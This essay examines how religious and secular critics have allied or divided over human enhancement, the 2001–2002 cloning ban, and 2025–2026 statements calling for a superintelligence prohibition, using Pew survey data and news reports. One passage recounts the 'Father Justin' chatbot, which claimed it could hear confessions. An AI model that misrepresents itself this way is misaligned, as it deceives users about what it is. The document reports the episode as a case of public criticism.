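Devout Americans are much more likely than others to object to human enhancement, but many people with little or no religion also object. The best figures come from two Pew surveys, reported in *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac, 2016) and *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* (Pew Research Center, 2022). In both, Pew grouped people by how often they pray and attend services and how important religion is to them.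 It asked them whether each technology meddles with nature and crosses a line, or is no different from other ways people try to better themselves.

| Survey | Technology | Crosses a line: most religious | Crosses a line: least religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Gene editing to protect babies from disease | 64% | 28% |
| March 2016 | Brain chip for better thinking | 65% | 36% |
| March 2016 | Synthetic blood for strength and stamina | 60% | 36% |
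| November 2021 | Gene editing to protect babies from disease | 72% | 36% at most |
| November 2021 | Brain chip for better thinking | 81% | 50% |
| November 2021 | Robotic exoskeleton for manual work | 48% | 22% at most |

The second survey asked about widespread use and described the brain chip differently, so opposition may not really have grown between the surveys. But the gap on brain chips was about 30 points in both.

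Despite that gap, there were nearly as many secular opponents of brain chips as devout ones. In 2021 about 18% of respondents were in the most religious group and 25% in the least religious. Devout opponents therefore made up about 15% of adults (0.18 × 81%), and opponents with little or no religion made up about 12.5% (0.25 × 50%). A campaign that addressed only the devout would miss the potential supporters in the second group.

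Opponents of gene editing for babies don't all have the same reasons. Among people who called it morally unacceptable in 2016, 34% said it changed God's plan, and 26% said it disrupted nature or crossed a line. Americans in general were also warier of extreme or permanent changes. Funk and colleagues found that 47% thought synthetic blood was appropriate if it only brought people up to their own peak, but 28% thought so if it took them far beyond any known human. They also found that 51% would find a brain chip less acceptable if its effects were irreversible. An objection to irreversible change might therefore appeal to both groups, though neither survey asked about machines replacing people.

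### The alliance against human cloning

Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In research cloning, scientists would create an embryo in the same way but destroy it for its stem cells, which they hoped would treat diseases such as Parkinson's. In July 2001 the US House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban both, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002).

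The Center for Genetics and Society, a liberal group that opposed cloning, pointed out that the ban's supporters included the socialist Bernie Sanders and the conservative Republican Tom DeLay. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 supporters who usually voted for abortion rights. The bill would still have passed by 244 to 183 if all 21 had switched sides. The alliance mattered more in the Senate, where neither side had a majority.

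Opponents of cloning formed three camps, which coordinated by email and in small meetings. Anti-abortion groups wanted to protect embryos. A group led by the conservative editor Bill Kristol warned that "designer babies" would threaten equality. A coalition of liberals who supported abortion rights feared that rich parents would buy genetic advantages for their children. According to National Journal, the anti-abortion groups publicly played down their role so that their new allies could approach liberal senators. Richard Doerflinger of the US Catholic bishops' conference welcomed an argument that "does not rely on the pro-life argument".

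Religious and secular critics agreed that redesigning human beings was dangerous. Judy Norsigian, who co-wrote the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, told a Senate committee that she shared the Catholic Church's concerns about inheritable genetic changes and a return of eugenics. In *Human Cloning* (Norsigian, 2002), she also argued that research cloning would put women's health at some risk. She calculated that cloning on the scale one scientist had described would take at least 5 to 8 million human eggs a year, and she expected poor women to supply most of them.

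Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who organised a petition of progressives against cloning, argued in The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* that both sides valued life for its own sake and disliked treating it as merely useful. But he admitted that conservatives campaigned for the unborn, while progressives campaigned for the poor, women, animals and the environment.

#### How embryos divided the allies

Norsigian supported taking stem cells from embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise destroy, which her anti-abortion allies opposed. Weiss (2002) reports in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows* that environmental groups didn't mention the welfare of embryos. Conservatives therefore wanted a permanent ban on research cloning, while most of their liberal allies wanted a moratorium until the government had set rules.

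Abortion caused further splits. Women's eNews' *Cloning Debate Splits Women's Health Movement* (2002) reported that some women's health advocates feared a total ban would set a precedent for protecting embryos from conception, and so weaken abortion rights. Senator Orrin Hatch, who opposed abortion, supported research cloning because he thought being pro-life included helping the sick.

Some of the liberal support was also weaker than it looked. For *Sins of Petition*, an article that favoured research cloning, The American Prospect contacted people who had signed Rifkin's petition. The historian Howard Zinn regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues", and two other academics couldn't remember signing. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew his name from a separate petition for a moratorium after anti-abortion campaigners used it for their own purposes.

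In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002) reports that members preferred stating their differences openly to forcing a "spurious consensus".

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Federal Policies on Cloning* records that the Senate never voted on the House bill. A later version passed the House and also stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service. Weiss thought Congress would almost certainly have banned cloned babies if that had been the only issue. But each of the main bills combined that ban with a disputed provision on research embryos, so the ban failed even though almost everyone supported it.

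The allies kept some respect for each other. In the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Strange Bedfellows* (2006), a Christian opponent of abortion praised Norsigian as a person of principle who thought human nature was worth fighting for.

### Joint statements on AI

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hardin quotes, is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It leaves out embryos and almost everything else that could divide its signers.

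The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The religious leaders Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti signed it, along with the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement doesn't mention God, dignity, human nature or transhumanism, or explain why superintelligence would be bad or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. A Catholic and an atheist could therefore sign it for different reasons, which is much like the way Maritain recommended reaching agreement on human rights.

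The next day, Kim and Moore signed a Jewish and Christian statement on AI at a summit in Rome, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) describes how this one appealed directly to human dignity and to the responsibilities of people of faith. So the two men used religious language with fellow believers but not in a mixed group.

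Two declarations in 2026 brought religious and secular groups together around the language of humanity and dignity. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came from a coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservatives and progressives. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), its 34 principles cover subjects including concentrated power, corporate accountability and keeping humans in charge. The preamble criticises transhumanism without naming it, warning that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself".

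The phrase "altering or replacing" combines two aims that secular critics often judge differently. Someone who supports gene editing could oppose replacing humanity and still dislike the preamble. The longer text includes something each group in the coalition wants, but also more for each to object to than the single sentence of 2025.

The Rome Declaration followed in July. Nobel laureates, scientists, former heads of state and religious leaders adopted it after a conference on AI and nuclear war, and called for AI to be based on human dignity (Dumont, 2026, *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio*). *Magnifica Humanitas* inspired the conference, and the Vatican hosted most of it (Vatican News, 2026, *Declaración de Roma*). The declaration also echoes Leo's language in its call to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI,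 nuclear disarmament*).

Churches have also joined narrower campaigns. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches signed a civil society statement asking states and technology companies to stop the military use of AI in choosing and attacking targets, according to Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*. A person could support that demand without a view on superintelligence.

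These statements prove that religious and secular critics can agree on wording, but not that the wording changed anyone's mind. Moore, for example, had already taken the same position in the letter to Trump, so his signature shows only that he found the new text acceptable. The cloning petitions also suggest that some signers may not have read a text closely.

### Contacts between churches, AI companies and campaigners

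Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Hedges (2026), in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, calls the presence of such an outsider very unusual. But Vatican officials had talked with technology leaders before. *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) mentions one series of these meetings, the Minerva Dialogues.

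The case for these contacts is that church leaders can learn how developers train AI systems, and developers can hear from people who don't profit from those systems. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025) argues that religious people create useful "friction" by raising concerns, such as dignity and transparency, that companies have reason to overlook. One of its examples is "Father Justin", a Catholic Answers chatbot that claimed it could hear confessions. After an outcry, the organisation stopped presenting the character as a priest within 48 hours.

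An AI company can ignore a bishop much more easily than Catholic Answers can, because Catholic Answers depends on Catholics' goodwill. A company also gains respectability from appearing beside the pope, whether or not it follows his advice. Some people will take Olah's presence to mean that Leo approves of Anthropic, although Leo wants AI development to slow down. A better test of such meetings is whether the company afterwards changes what it builds or how it tests its systems.

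Churches also have ties to groups that campaign on AI risk, especially the Future of Life Institute. It supports the programme for pastors and imams run by the Institute for Security and Technology and its partner. According to Time, representatives of the Future of Life Institute gave journalists the evangelical letter to Trump. The institute also launched the superintelligence statement and published *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), which announced the Pro-Human declaration. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes how the institute's project on traditional religions brought religious leaders and computer scientists together in Washington in June 2026.

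Anyone who counts all these projects as separate signs of religious concern about AI will overestimate how much of that concern arose independently. Campaign groups can legitimately look for allies, and clergy can sign a letter sincerely whoever organises it.

### Should superintelligence wait, or never come?

Some supporters of the 2025 statement want superintelligence to wait until it is safe, while others don't want it at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that, in the poll released with the statement, 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can make it safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% support for waiting appears to combine the two groups. If so, nearly half of the 64%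 (30 ÷ 64 = 47%) would still object after scientists had agreed that the technology was safe.

The signers disagree in the same way. Moore called creating superintelligence "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", while Bengio described what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed, said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense.

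As long as nobody can control superintelligence, both groups want the same thing. The conflict will begin when a company claims that it has met the conditions. It will need to show "strong public buy-in", but if 30% of people still say never, support can't rise above 70%, and someone would have to decide whether that was enough.

The history of embryo research shows how a delay can turn into a ban. A 1970s rule allowed federal funding for such research once a special ethics board had approved it, but Weiss reports that the government never set up the board, so the money never came. People who want only a delay therefore have good reason to ask who will judge the evidence and by what standard, while those who want a permanent ban may prefer to leave that vague.

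### Choosing embryos

AI could revive the dispute that divided the cloning alliance. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot linked paragraph 117 of *Magnifica Humanitas* to companies that use AI to screen IVF embryos for disease, height or likely intelligence. He worried that the pressure to optimise people could lead us to sacrifice actual human beings.

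A secular critic might agree with Baggot about screening embryos for intelligence but not about screening them for disease. *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* (Dutchen, 2024) describes a survey in which nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for the risk of certain conditions, but only about a third approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease. Someone who believes that every embryo is a human being would consider it wrong to discard one in either case.

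*Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025), published by a conservative think tank, reports that four in five people had at least some concerns about how parents and companies could use embryo screening. This doesn't show that they oppose it, since someone can have concerns about a technology and still want it. The published results also don't compare religious and non-religious people. Of the policies Brown suggests, a rule against using predictive algorithms for traits unrelated to health would probably attract more secular support than a ban on all such tests.

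A campaign can leave embryos out if it is limited to superintelligence, but not if it opposes transhumanism in general, because choosing children's traits is one of transhumanists' goals.

### Could an AI system deserve moral concern?

In the cloning debate, religious conservatives gave moral status to embryos that many of their allies regarded as just cells. With AI, the positions could be reversed. Some secular critics think a machine could one day suffer, while Pope Leo and many evangelicals hold that a machine can't have the moral standing of a person.

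The two sides could still agree not to build such machines, one out of concern for the machines and the other because it sees them as a false imitation of people. They would find it harder to agree about AI systems that already exist. A developer might want to test a system by deceiving it thousands of times, or to delete it when it misbehaves. Someone who is sure that the system feels nothing would see these as sensible precautions, but someone who thinks it might suffer would say they need a justification, which a slogan such as "humans first" doesn't provide.

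### Transhumanists who warn, and transhumanists who pray

Some people who are most worried about AI also hope it will transform human life. Woodward describes a debate between people who expect AI to cure disease and even overcome death and others who expect a catastrophe. The same person can think either outcome is possible, depending on whether developers learn to control AI first. Nick Bostrom, who defends enhancement but is wary of superintelligence, comes close to this position.

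Someone with Bostrom's views could sign the 2025 statement, but would probably recognize himself in the "influential fringe" that the Pro-Human declaration describes. Religious speakers who cite warnings from such people should expect the congregation to ask what else those people believe. Speakers can honestly answer that a person can be right about a danger and still be wrong about what would make a good future.

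Other transhumanists are religious. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association connect enhancement with the Latter-day Saint belief that people can become like God, and regard technology as one of the means God has provided for doing so. The Christian Transhumanist Association also rejects the idea that faith and transhumanism are opposed.

Less radical versions of this view are common. In Pew's 2016 focus groups, some participants answered the charge of playing God by saying God intended people to make the most of their abilities. In the 2021 survey, 26% of highly religious Americans said editing babies' genes to prevent disease was no different from other ways people try to better themselves, and 50% said the same about exoskeletons. These people aren't necessarily transhumanists, since many may want to prevent disease without wanting to overcome death.

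A sermon that presents transhumanism as a rival religion may alienate some believers who would support limits on AI. A Christian who thinks God wants people to cure ageing can still believe that nobody should build a machine people can't control, and may be especially keen to prevent a disaster that would end that research.
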